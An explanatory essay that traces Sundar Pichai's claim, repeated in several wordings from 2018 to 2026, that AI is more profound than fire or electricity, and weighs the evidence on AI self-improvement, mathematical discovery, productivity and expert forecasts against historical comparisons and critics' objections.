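# Sundar Pichai's claim that AI is more profound than fire or electricity

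## What Pichai has said since 2018

Sundar Pichai is the chief executive of Google and, since 2019, of its parent company Alphabet. In January 2018 he said that artificial intelligence (AI) is more profound than electricity or fire, and he has repeated the comparison since. Google is a leading AI developer. It bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014, according to CBS News' transcript of a 2023 broadcast, *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?* It now makes its own AI chips and the Gemini family of AI models.

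Pichai compared AI to fire and electricity on at least six occasions between 2018 and 2025, in six different wordings. People tend to quote the claim as one fixed sentence, but some versions are much stronger than others.

### January 2018: the town hall and Davos

The comparison dates from a town hall in San Francisco held by the television channel MSNBC and the technology news site Recode. Morris (2018), in *Google CEO Has No Regrets About Firing Author of Anti-Diversity Memo*, wrote the next day that the event took place on Friday 19 January. Kara Swisher of Recode and Ari Melber of MSNBC interviewed Pichai and Susan Wojcicki, then the head of YouTube.

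"AI is one of the most important things that humanity is working on," Pichai said, according to Gizmodo Australia. He continued, "It's more profound than, I don't know, electricity or fire." (Other reports have "I dunno".) When Swisher objected that fire is "pretty good", Pichai answered that "it kills people, too". He added that people had learned to harness fire but still had to overcome its downsides, so AI was also a concern.

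People who repeat this exchange tend to leave out two details. Pichai said "I don't know" just before giving the two examples, which makes him sound as if he was searching for something big enough to compare AI with. He may have had a considered ranking of inventions in mind, but nothing in the exchange suggests it. And when Swisher pressed him on fire, he defended the comparison by pointing to fire's dangers, so "profound" covered harm as well as benefit from the start.

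MSNBC more likely showed the programme on Sunday 28 January than on Friday 26 January, the date given in Android Authority's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says artificial intelligence is like fire* (2018). The announcement on BroadwayWorld gave the premiere as "Sunday at 9:00 pm", and on Monday 29 January Tubefilter's *YouTube CEO Susan Wojcicki, Google CEO Sundar Pichai Talk Jobs* (2018) reported that the whole episode was online. The channel had first planned to air it on 19 January, the day it was taped, according to Tubefilter's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai, YouTube CEO Susan Wojcicki To Help Recode* (2018).

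By then Pichai had already repeated the claim more firmly. On 24 January, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland, he said, "AI is probably the most important thing humanity has ever worked on," as quoted in the Forum's *Artificial intelligence could be our saviour, according to the CEO of Google*. He went on to call it "something more profound than electricity or fire". Five days earlier he had said "one of the most important things", and had hedged with an "I don't know" that he left out at Davos.

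Pichai's unhedged wording is the version that lasted. In June 2026, the technology site TechRadar revived the saying in *Quote of the day by Google CEO Sundar Pichai* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026), with a headline that described AI as "more profound than electricity or fire". Pichai put it that way at Davos, though he had hedged at the town hall.

### From "one of" to "will ever"

Back at Davos on 22 January 2020, Pichai told an interviewer that "AI is one of the most profound things we're working on as humanity", as Bloomberg News' *Google CEO thinks AI will be more a profound change than fire* (2020) reported. He again ranked it above fire and electricity, this time without any hedge, but he brought back the qualifier "one of". Taken literally, this is an odd combination, because it puts AI above fire but allows that other things humanity is working on might be just as profound, and nobody seems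 to have asked him what those are.

Pichai strengthened the claim most in July 2021, in an interview with Amol Rajan of the BBC. BBC News' *Google boss Sundar Pichai warns of threats to internet freedom* quoted him calling AI "the most profound technology that humanity will ever develop and work on". He also added the internet to the comparison, saying that "if you think about fire or electricity or the internet, it's like that", only more so.

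At Davos in 2018 Pichai compared AI with everything humanity "has ever" worked on. In 2021 he made the much bolder claim, using "will ever", that AI would surpass every technology still to come, including those nobody has thought of. Nobody could check that claim against the historical record. About the only way to defend it is to suppose that AI will contribute to most later inventions, so that their effects count partly as its own, and Pichai did eventually say something close to that.

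In April 2023 Pichai spoke to the CBS news programme *60 Minutes*. Prakash (2023), in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says that A.I. could be 'more profound'*, quoted him as saying that he had "always thought" of AI as more profound than any other technology then in development, and more profound than fire, electricity "or anything that we've done in the past". The comparison was again limited to past and present technologies. This time he gave a reason, saying that AI "gets to the essence of what intelligence is, what humanity is".

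Prakash attributed these words to the interview that aired on Sunday 16 April, but they are not in CBS's transcript of the broadcast. They may come from the extra interview material that CBS put online, which included a companion piece, CBS News' *How Google's "Don't be evil" motto has evolved for the AI age*. In the transcript, the correspondent, Scott Pelley, brings up fire and electricity in the opening lines. Pichai does call AI "a very, very profound technology" there, but the reason he gives is about business rather than the nature of intelligence. He says AI will affect "every product across every company".

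### 2025 and 2026

Pichai returned to the claim in June 2025 on the computer scientist Lex Fridman's podcast. Fridman asked whether AI might one day be the greatest multiplier of productivity in the history of civilisation, ahead of farming, industrial machinery and electricity. According to the podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, Pichai replied that he had said years earlier, he thought in 2017 or 2018, that "AI is the most profound technology humanity will ever work on" and that it would be more profound than fire or electricity. "I have to back myself," he added, before giving new reasons, including how fast AI is improving and its capacity to improve itself.

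He had merged two statements in his memory. He did compare AI with fire and electricity in January 2018, but neither of his statements from that month includes "will ever", which he used in the BBC interview three and a half years later. The slip is small, and the first Davos version is fairly close to what he remembered. Still, the slip makes his record look more consistent than it was, as does his use of "always" in 2023. His 2018 statements were looser, but a reader who took the 2025 account at face value would think he had made the full forecast before ChatGPT and most of the AI products now in use, and had simply held to it.

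Pichai has continued to use the superlative since then, but not the comparison. In a November 2025 interview, he again called AI "the most profound technology" that humankind had worked on. BBC News' *Google boss warns 'no company is going to be immune'* focused mainly on his remarks about irrational investment. It covers AI's electricity consumption but doesn't include a comparison of AI with electricity or fire. He instead compared AI with the internet, saying that nobody now questions whether the internet was profound.

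On 19 February 2026, Pichai addressed world leaders at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. The prepared text, *No technology has me dreaming bigger than AI* (Pichai, 2026), describes AI as "the biggest platform shift of our lifetimes". In the technology industry, a platform shift is a change in the base on which companies build their products, such as the move from desktop computers to smartphones. Pichai's 2026 claim is far smaller than his comparison with fire and electricity, because he was twelve in 1984 and has lived through the arrival of the personal computer, the web and the mobile phone, but not of electric power or fire. The speech mentions electricity once, as something that parts of the world still lack, when Pichai praises Uganda's government for using AI and satellite images to decide where to electrify first.

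Two months after New Delhi, Pichai was calling AI "the most profound technology yet", so his remarks there should not be read as a retreat. Business Today's *Sundar Pichai's AI warning* (2026) attributed the later quotation to another *60 Minutes* interview. "Yet" limits the claim to technologies that already exist, and fire is again absent from the article. *Google's Sundar Pichai chose optimism over AI at Stanford* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he sidestepped AI in his commencement address at Stanford University in June 2026. Pichai most likely has a stock phrase that he adapts, or leaves out, to suit the occasion. That is a reason to examine what the phrase could mean rather than rely too heavily on any one wording.

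### What "profound" could mean

Pichai has left both "AI" and "profound" vague. Gizmodo Australia complained after the 2021 interview that he never said what he counted as artificial intelligence, and he did not define "profound" on any of these occasions. His remarks support at least three readings, which are worth separating because evidence for one may not support another.

**Total effect on human life.** On this reading, a technology is profound if people live very differently because of it. Most of Pichai's examples fit this reading. He spoke of a cure for cancer at the town hall, of clean and cheap energy at Davos that same week, and of health care and education in 2021. So does a story he often tells about the rotary telephone his family in Chennai waited five years to get. Before it came, he told Fridman, he would travel two hours to a hospital to collect blood test results, only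 to be told to come back the next day because they weren't ready. With the phone, this took a five-minute call. He also told Fridman that, after having surgery himself, he had felt for a moment that anaesthesia must be the greatest invention. These judgements are about what life is like with or without a technology, and hardly about money. Fire is very hard to surpass on this reading, since cooked food, warmth, light after dark and worked metal all depend on it or did for most of history.

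**Economic effect.** On this reading, the technologies that matter most are what economists call general-purpose technologies, which are used across most of the economy, keep improving, and prompt further inventions. Electricity is the standard example. It lit factories, then drove their machines, then made possible whole industries that nobody had planned for. Pichai came close to this definition in 2021, when he called AI a "very profound enabling technology" with a "foundational role" in nearly every part of life, and closer still in 2023 with the phrase "every product across every company". Fridman's question about productivity was also economic. Nobody kept accounts when people first mastered fire, so there is no figure for its contribution to compare with AI's, and in practice AI's economic effect can be compared only with electricity's.

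Pichai's 2023 remark about "the essence of what intelligence is" can be read as a claim that AI differs in kind from fire and electricity. Fire and electricity supply heat, light and power, and people decide what to do with them. AI does some of the deciding and inventing. If that is what makes AI profound, the claim is about what kind of thing AI is, not how large its effects are. A machine could reproduce part of human thought but be too expensive or unreliable to change daily life as much as the electric light did.

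Recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI and each generation speeds up the next, might connect the difference in kind to a difference in size. No earlier technology has done this. Better electric motors helped engineers build still better ones, but the engineers had to think of the improvements. Pichai made the point himself in 2025, when he told Fridman that AI is "recursively self-improving". This could also give "will ever" a clear sense, since a technology that invents its successors can be partly credited with what they achieve.

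Other people in the field have made similar comparisons. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, was calling AI "the new electricity" before Pichai's town hall. Ng's slogan is about economics and is more modest than Pichai's claim, because it treats AI as electricity's equal. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China, went as far as Pichai when he said in 2019 that AI would change the world more than anything else in human history, including electricity. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of DeepMind, told CBS News in 2023 that he had always believed AI would be "the most important invention that humanity will ever make". Sam Altman, who later led OpenAI, preferred to compare AI to nuclear fission, according to a 2018 CNBC report reproduced on the blog apicciano.

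Pichai has also changed the tense of his claim. At the town hall in January 2018, he said that AI *is* more profound than electricity or fire. As a statement about effects already felt, that was plainly false. Most consumers then knew AI as the voice assistant in a smart speaker or as a selling point for Google's Pixel phones, while electricity had been changing how people live and work for well over a century, and fire for hundreds of thousands of years. The claim is worth arguing about only as a forecast or as a statement about AI's nature, which could already have been true in 2018. By 2025 Pichai was using the future tense, telling Fridman that AI "will be bigger than all of those". That wording openly compares what AI may do with what fire and electricity have already done.

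## The case that AI will matter more than fire or electricity

Pichai gave his fullest defence of the claim in June 2025, on the Lex Fridman Podcast, when Fridman asked how AI would rank in a history written a thousand years from now. He gave his reasons in a few spoken sentences. In order, they come to roughly this:

1. AI affects nearly everything, as electricity and the internet did.
2. AI is improving faster than any earlier technology.
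3. Nobody can see a ceiling on what AI will be able to do.
4. AI can improve itself.
5. AI speeds up invention, because it can create and build things on its own.
6. So the effects of AI will far surpass those of every earlier technology.

Some of these premises support the claim much more than others. Affecting nearly everything would only make AI as important as electricity. (Pichai said this about electricity and the internet but never quite said it about AI, where he seems to have assumed it.) We can infer from AI's fast improvement how soon its effects might come, but little about how large they will be. Aircraft went from the Wright brothers to jet airliners in about fifty years, but airliners today fly no faster than they did in the 1960s. There may also be a limit to AI's improvement even if nobody can see one.

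That leaves self-improvement and the speeding up of invention, the properties Pichai singled out as new. His conclusion follows from them only if faster invention leads to a larger effect on people's lives, an assumption he left unstated.

Pichai also wavered on whether AI already improves itself. "It's recursively self-improving," he said, and then immediately, "it's capable of that." When Fridman called it an open question whether AI could come to build better versions of itself, Pichai agreed and spoke of a time "when it can do novel, self-directed research". His example was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which he had watched go from clueless to strong in a day. But AlphaGo got better at Go by playing against itself, inside a training procedure that people had written. The argument depends on AI designing better versions of itself, which AlphaGo did not do.

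### Recency bias

Pichai himself raised the best-known objection, that people may overrate the technology of their own time, just as sports fans are tempted to call the player in front of them the greatest of all time. He said he had not lived through the arrival of electricity, and that he had not appreciated anaesthesia until he had surgery. But he said he could still argue "from first principles" that AI would be bigger.

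Arguing from first principles presumably means starting from what AI can do and ignoring how impressive it is to watch. This helps, but the premises can still be biased. People close to a new technology tend to say things like "progressing so fast", and an electrical engineer in the 1890s could have said the same about electricity and added that there was no limit in sight.

Pichai also applied his first principles only to AI, listing its properties and saying almost nothing about what electricity or fire had done. The anaesthesia story suggests that this is a serious gap and, if anything, counts against his conclusion. Anaesthesia went to the top of his list on the day he had a reason to think about it, then dropped back. Old technologies that work well are easy to forget, and there may be many others, such as sewers or writing, that he never had reason to think about. A better safeguard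 would be to decide in advance what AI has to do to count as more profound than fire or electricity.

### What AI would have to exceed

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, offer a scale for this. They start from the idea of practically irreversible change, meaning change that no motivated group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. They then ask how broad the change is, and how extreme. This gives three levels:

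- *Narrowly transformative AI* would permanently change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare.
- *Transformative AI* would change most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. A rise in productivity across the whole economy would be a key sign of it.
- *Radically transformative AI* would also shift the basic measures of human progress and well-being, on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

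Electricity is on the middle level, so AI would clearly outrank it by reaching the top one. People could check this against long-run figures such as world output per head, which turned sharply upwards with the industrial revolution. AI might instead do somewhat more than electricity without reaching the top level. The ranking would then be a matter of degree, and historians could argue about it indefinitely.

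Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define each level of their scale by AI's *potential* for change, because nobody can be certain of a technology's effects in advance. That is reasonable for planning, but a technology that could have transformed society and never did would still qualify. To test whether AI has mattered more than electricity, the scale would have to measure what AI actually changed.

They also found no clear evidence that any single technology has reached the top level alone. The industrial revolution came from a cluster of technologies, along with other changes in society. They suggest AI might be an exception because it is a method that gives rise to its own cluster, including language processing, computer vision and robotics. But electricity also gave rise to a cluster, including the motor, the telephone and the computer. If AI gets credit for everything built on it, electricity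 should too, and AI then starts to look like one of electricity's effects.

The same problem is worse with fire. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone open their paper by quoting Pichai and ask what "more profound than fire or electricity" would mean, but they never place fire on their scale. It would surely belong at the top. Fire gave people cooked food, warmth, light and metal, and let them live in climates that would otherwise have killed them. It hardened clay into pots and bricks and later drove the steam engine. Most of the world's electricity still comes from burning fuel.

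Fire may also have changed human bodies. The primatologist Richard Wrangham argued in *Catching Fire* (2009) that cooking made us human. Cooked food is softer and provides more energy, so ancestors who cooked could manage with smaller teeth and shorter guts, and had energy to spare for a larger brain. Wrangham dates the change to *Homo erectus*, nearly two million years ago. He points out that people who eat only raw food today tend to lose weight, and that many women on such diets stop menstruating.

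Other researchers dispute this, mainly because of the dates. The oldest widely accepted traces of fire at a site where early humans lived, South Africa's Wonderwerk Cave, are about a million years old, and signs of regular use are much more recent. Eating meat and using stone tools to cut and pound food could explain some of the same changes in anatomy. The hypothesis is plausible but unproven, and fire would be very hard to surpass even if it is wrong. If Wrangham is right, AI would have to change what kind of animal people are to surpass fire, which seems difficult without something like the deliberate redesign of human biology.

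The comparisons with electricity and fire should therefore be judged separately. AI could come to matter more than electricity within a few decades, in ways that economists could measure. It would probably take closer to the thousand years in Fridman's question for AI to matter more than fire.

### Whether AI is improving itself

When Pichai spoke in June 2025, there was a little evidence that AI could help improve AI, and by late 2026 there was much more. A month before he spoke, Google DeepMind had announced AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and tests programs, and reported that it had cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by about 1%.

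The most detailed evidence comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

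The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's best estimate was that scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

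METR tentatively guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest accounting, Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace without that help, instead of 1.9 times.

This supports Pichai's claim, but it comes from one company and outsiders can check only part of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz took the findings as a sign that full recursive self-improvement might be less than a year away. But in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted that the acceleration is hard to see in publicly released models alone. It shows up once the company's internal models are included.

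Pichai called AI "recursively self-improving" before October 2025, when the slower period that METR used as its baseline ended. Progress at Anthropic was still at its old pace, which makes his use of the present tense questionable, though the remark has held up well as a forecast.

In November, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published figures on its own research in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded 79% of the time at checking on training runs but failed 75% of the time on complex code for running finished models.

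Kahn (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, that OpenAI's agents were doing three days of work for every day of work by its human researchers. But the company said in November that "humans are still central to AI development", according to Udinmwen.

It is also unclear how far METR's result applies to messier work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers. Much of research, however, is deciding which question to ask and whether an answer matters. If index scores grow twice as fast, the gain in useful research could therefore be smaller, or conceivably larger.

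This evidence concerns AI that helps people do research. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says it has AI that improves itself unaided. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. People at the company still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, which would also work under supervision, by March 2028. A timeline in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* lists autonomous agents under "today" and the next stage, in which Claude continuously improves Claude, under "20XX?".

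The parts of research that people still do can limit how much AI speeds up the whole process. Suppose a researcher spends half their time writing code and the other half deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If AI made the coding instantaneous and changed nothing else, the researcher would work only twice as fast. OpenAI similarly warned, when discussing its own figures, that overall progress would probably lag behind the growth in code and experiments.

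For AI progress to keep accelerating in a feedback loop, each generation of models must speed up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement. Otherwise, the pace may double once and then level off. Lorica noted that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. A feedback loop is therefore a real possibility, but about a year of faster growth is too little to distinguish it from a one-time increase.

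### Whether AI speeds up invention

The evidence that AI speeds up discovery is strongest in mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results from about 4,000 open problems it had given its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. It estimates that each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average and cost, very roughly, between $100 and $1,000. Only 21% were counterexamples, so the model was mostly proving general statements, not just searching for exceptions to them.

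On 20 November the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics, was also proved by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, using the company's internal Claude models.

Many of the October problems were prominent, which makes it less likely that the laboratories simply picked problems that suited their systems. Leech and colleagues count apparent proofs of 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems rank highest. The change has also been quick. djbinder recalled in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) that the big news in mid-2025 was OpenAI and Google DeepMind winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. By late 2026, AI systems and people with heavy AI help had solved dozens of open problems within a few months.

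Pichai's premise that AI "will dramatically accelerate creation itself" is already true of mathematics, but mathematics is probably the easiest case. A proof needs no laboratory or factory, and a computer can check it, which gives an AI system a clear signal of success. Few other kinds of invention have these advantages.

### From faster research to changed lives

Even in mathematics, AI's advances have so far had almost no effect on daily life. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the day of the October release one of the biggest in mathematical history, but he also wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of the results. One result is a faster method for computing the Fourier transform, which underlies much of signal processing. It broke a barrier that had stood since the 1960s, but by so little that Aaronson doesn't expect anyone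 to use it soon.

Aaronson thinks it is a mistake to make much of this, because mathematics has its practical effects later, once people understand the new ideas and apply them elsewhere. He may well be right, but when he wrote, hardly anyone had understood any of the proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years towards one of the conjectures on the list, and she found the AI's proof almost impossible to read without AI help. If a theorem has to be understood to be useful, proving theorems faster may only add to the number waiting to be understood. As Aaronson acknowledges, AI could also do the understanding and applying, but that would take more than the ability to prove theorems.

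Pichai's own example shows that a discovery's scientific importance can be a poor guide to its effect on human life. The chemist Humphry Davy noticed in 1800 that nitrous oxide dulled pain and suggested that surgeons might use it. Surgeons kept operating on conscious patients for more than forty years, until dentists and surgeons in the United States took up nitrous oxide and ether in the 1840s. The scientific discovery was modest, and a count of discoveries in 1801 would not have shown how enormous its effect would be.

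The unstated premise in Pichai's argument therefore has the least evidence behind it. Faster research makes a larger effect more likely, and if AI comes to do research on ageing or energy as well as it now does mathematics, the effect could be very large. But new drugs still have to be tested in people and new power stations still have to be built, and AI speeds up those steps much less than it speeds up proving theorems. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scale is based on lasting changes in how people live, or in measures such as output and life expectancy, so theorems and benchmark scores do not count by themselves.

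## The case that AI is another electricity, or that the claim is hype

Research changes most people's lives only once they use its results, which took about forty years with electricity. Some critics use this history to argue that AI is at most another electricity. Others object to Pichai's motives because the company he runs profits if people believe him.

### How electricity reached the factory

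Thomas Edison opened his Pearl Street power station in New York in 1882, but American factories gained little from electricity until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), published when economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity, or output per hour worked.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. The machines had to stand where the belts could reach them, and the shafts had to keep turning even when only a few machines were in use. Many of the first owners to switch to electricity replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, so they gained very little.

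The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own small motor. They could then use lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order the work required. But this often meant building a new factory, and scrapping an old one that still worked was rarely profitable. By 1900 electricity drove less than 5% of factory machinery, according to *The Productivity Paradox*, an online summary of David's argument. That share took roughly another twenty years to reach half.

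In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright argue that electricity was only one cause of the 1920s surge. Immigration had fallen and wages had risen, for example, which gave employers another reason to reorganise production. If historians still argue over how much of that growth to credit to electricity, economists will struggle to measure AI's contribution while it is happening.

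### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to follow a similar path. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people will absorb gradually and can keep under control, rather than something like a new species. The word doesn't imply that AI is minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish invention, innovation and diffusion. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan uses programming as an example. Large language models are the invention, and an AI code editor built on them is an innovation. Diffusion begins when individuals use such products to make simple apps, and goes further as people adapt what they do to the tools. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but a hospital that wants to use it has to test it, retrain staff and settle who is liable for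 mistakes. In fields where errors are dangerous, Narayanan and Kapoor expect use to lag decades behind what the technology can do.

This objection is mainly about speed, which Pichai's comparison leaves out. Electricity took forty years to transform factories but still transformed them, so Pichai could be right about AI's eventual importance even if its effects take until the 2060s. The objection is stronger against his claim, quoted by Fortune in February 2026, that the AI build-out was moving "10 times faster" than earlier industrial revolutions. Companies may well be building data centres at that pace, but that doesn't mean hospitals and courts will reorganise ten times faster.

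The main disagreement is over whether AI can do some of the reorganising itself. An electric motor could not redesign a factory, but an AI system can write the software a company needs to use AI. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, describes AI as "synthetic labor" that firms can copy almost instantly. If an AI system can do an existing job much as a person would, the firm has less to rebuild. The forecaster Peter Wildeford argues in the Future of Life Institute's *Why AI Is Not a Normal Technology* that AI is neither a normal technology nor a bubble.

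But better AI would not remove every delay, because some are deliberate. Regulators are slow partly because they are supposed to be careful. AI will probably spread faster than electricity did, though much faster in software than in medicine.

Experts' forecasts for AI are closer to electricity's pace than to Pichai's. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) estimates that people used generative AI in about 4% of American work hours in late 2024. The median expert on the panel expected 18% by 2030. That share would rise by two to three percentage points a year, about as fast as electric drive spread through factories between 1900 and 1920. The match is partly luck, because the two measures are quite different, but the experts were not expecting AI to spread ten times faster than electricity did.

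Narayanan and Kapoor returned to their thesis in September 2025, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Interest in it had surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many people. They found this strange, because their thesis doesn't depend on whether one new model is good. By the same reasoning, the mathematical results of autumn 2026 don't refute it. They accept that their view can look almost tautological, but say it is worth stating because others expect superintelligence. That is a fair reason to state it, but the thesis is still about as hard to test as Pichai's claim.

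### Funk's test

Jeffrey Funk, who writes about technology bubbles, proposed a test that doesn't require waiting decades. In March 2024, in Mind Matters' *Sundar Pichai Says AI Will Be as Big as Fire*, he argued that a technology's early users tell us a lot about its future. Steam engines ground grain, sawed timber and helped make paper and iron. Electricity let factories arrange their machine tools around the work. Funk then looked at what large companies were doing with generative AI:

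- Qualcomm, a chip maker, wanted more marketing content for social media.
- Ecolab, a water-management company, was testing it on rivals' earnings reports.
- Cisco, a networking company, had used it to analyse a tense exchange of messages between an employee and a manager.

Funk also noted that executives were questioning a price of $30 a month per employee. That comes to $360 a year, or about half a percent of a $75,000 salary, so the executives apparently doubted that AI made their staff even that much more productive. He concluded that AI was not as big as fire and that the bubble would pop.

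This was a reasonable judgement of AI's uses in early 2024, but a poor basis for a forecast. ChatGPT was sixteen months old, and Funk was comparing its first uses with what steam engines did after decades of improvement. For much of the eighteenth century, steam engines mainly pumped water out of mines, so they would have failed Funk's test too.

Some of Funk's evidence is also out of date. He complained that companies used AI for support work and hardly ever for their main business, but AI developers now use it for a large part of theirs. The bubble had not popped by November 2025 either, when Alphabet's shares had doubled in seven months. But high share prices don't answer Funk, because they are forecasts as well. A better answer would be a list of ordinary industries that AI has changed as much as steam changed milling, and that list is still short.

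### What the productivity figures can show

American output per hour outside farming rose 2.1% between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, published in November 2026. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported that it rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter alone, but only 0.3% in manufacturing.

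The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (August 2026) reports average productivity growth of 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, and 2.1% a year since then. But the average since 1947 is also 2.1%, so growth has recovered from a weak period to its usual rate.

It is also hard to say how much AI contributed. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) found that industries using more AI had faster productivity growth, but that AI use explained little of the overall improvement. Economists quoted in Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) pointed to weak hiring, which has slowed growth in hours worked while output has kept rising.

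Building AI can also raise output before anyone uses it. The Harvard economist Jason Furman estimated that data centres and related investment accounted for roughly 90% of American growth in the first half of 2025, according to The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. Efficiency grew by just 0.07% in the year to early 2026, on a measure cited in Luck's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* that allows for how hard firms are working their existing staff and equipment.

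These figures don't refute Pichai, though, because even a large effect would be hard to see this early. Suppose AI raised productivity growth from 1.5% a year, the 2007–2019 rate, to 2.5%. After 20 years, the difference would be:

- At 1.5%, output per hour is 1.015²⁰ ≈ 1.35 times its starting level.
- At 2.5%, it is 1.025²⁰ ≈ 1.64 times its starting level.
- The ratio is 1.64 / 1.35 ≈ 1.22, so output per hour is about 22% higher than it would otherwise have been.

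That is more than an extra day's output from every five-day week. But the annualised quarterly rate swung from 5.2% in the third quarter of 2025 to 0.8% in the first quarter of 2026, so an extra percentage point would be very hard to detect for years.

It may also be too early to see AI's effect on economic output. If ChatGPT's release in 2022 corresponds to the opening of the Pearl Street power station in 1882, then 2026 corresponds to 1886, when nobody could have found electricity's effect in the output figures. But believers in AI can use this excuse indefinitely. A technology that will never raise output can look the same in its early years, and people remember electricity's long wait because it eventually succeeded.

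Pichai's comparison would be easier to judge against a benchmark set in advance. Robert Gordon's *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) puts American productivity growth at about 2.8% a year between 1920 and 1970, the half-century in which electricity and the internal combustion engine had their largest effects. If productivity growth is still around 2% in the 2040s, it will be hard to argue that AI has mattered more to the economy than electricity did. Pichai could still point to benefits that output per hour mostly leaves out, such as the hospital trips his family's telephone saved.

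### Where experts rank AI

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel that Murphy and colleagues described, asked experts how likely AI was to reach each level of the "Technological Richter Scale" by 2040. The statistician Nate Silver devised this scale to rank technologies by their effect on society, so the question is almost exactly the one Pichai's claim raises. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from April and May 2026, including those for superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Some of the examples below come from SuperDataScience's *Odds of AGI by 2040*.

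| Level AI reaches by 2040 | Examples | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or lower (7 is "technology of the decade") | Credit cards | about 30% | about 34% |
| 8, "technology of the century" | Electricity, the automobile | 35% | 34% |
| 9, "technology of the millennium" | Agriculture, the printing press | 24% | 23% |
| 10, "technology of the epoch" | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

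Experts therefore gave AI about a 35% chance of ranking above electricity by 2040, and about a 70% chance of at least matching it. Most thought Pichai's claim more likely false than true by that date, but few can have thought it absurd. The examples don't include fire, but it would presumably be at level 9 or 10, so AI's chance of surpassing it must be much lower.

The panel may be too cautious about what AI can do. In 2025 its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. One of them, the Riemann hypothesis, was solved in November 2026. However, the panel may overestimate AI's social effects. In 2040 it will be eighteen years since ChatGPT was released, and eighteen years after the Pearl Street power station opened, electricity drove less than 5% of factory machinery.

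### Gizmodo's complaints

Other critics focused more on what the comparison revealed about Pichai than on measuring AI's effects. Gizmodo (2018) called the comparison absurd because the servers that run AI need electricity, and arrogant because people harnessed fire and electricity from nature, whereas Google makes AI in an office complex. It also complained that AI was still in its infancy, and that Pichai was warning about its dangers while his company worked to make it more powerful.

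The point about servers is weak, because a technology can matter more than the things it depends on. If it couldn't, nothing could ever be more profound than fire. Electric power depends on copper mining, but few people would say that copper mining has therefore changed the world more.

The complaint about arrogance is partly about tone, and it only partly holds, because lightning is natural but companies built the generators and power lines that made electricity useful. Gizmodo's point about AI's infancy was stronger. It contrasted talk of AI's power to save or damn humanity with a product that could find pictures of kittens hugging. That was a fair description of the gap between the claim and the evidence in 2018, though the gap is much smaller now.

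### Epochalism

The writer Evgeny Morozov has criticized claims like this more generally. In *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013), he called the habit of treating one's own time as a historic break "epochalism." He was writing about the internet, and argued that people who believed it had changed everything tended to ignore history and assume that older institutions had to adapt to it.

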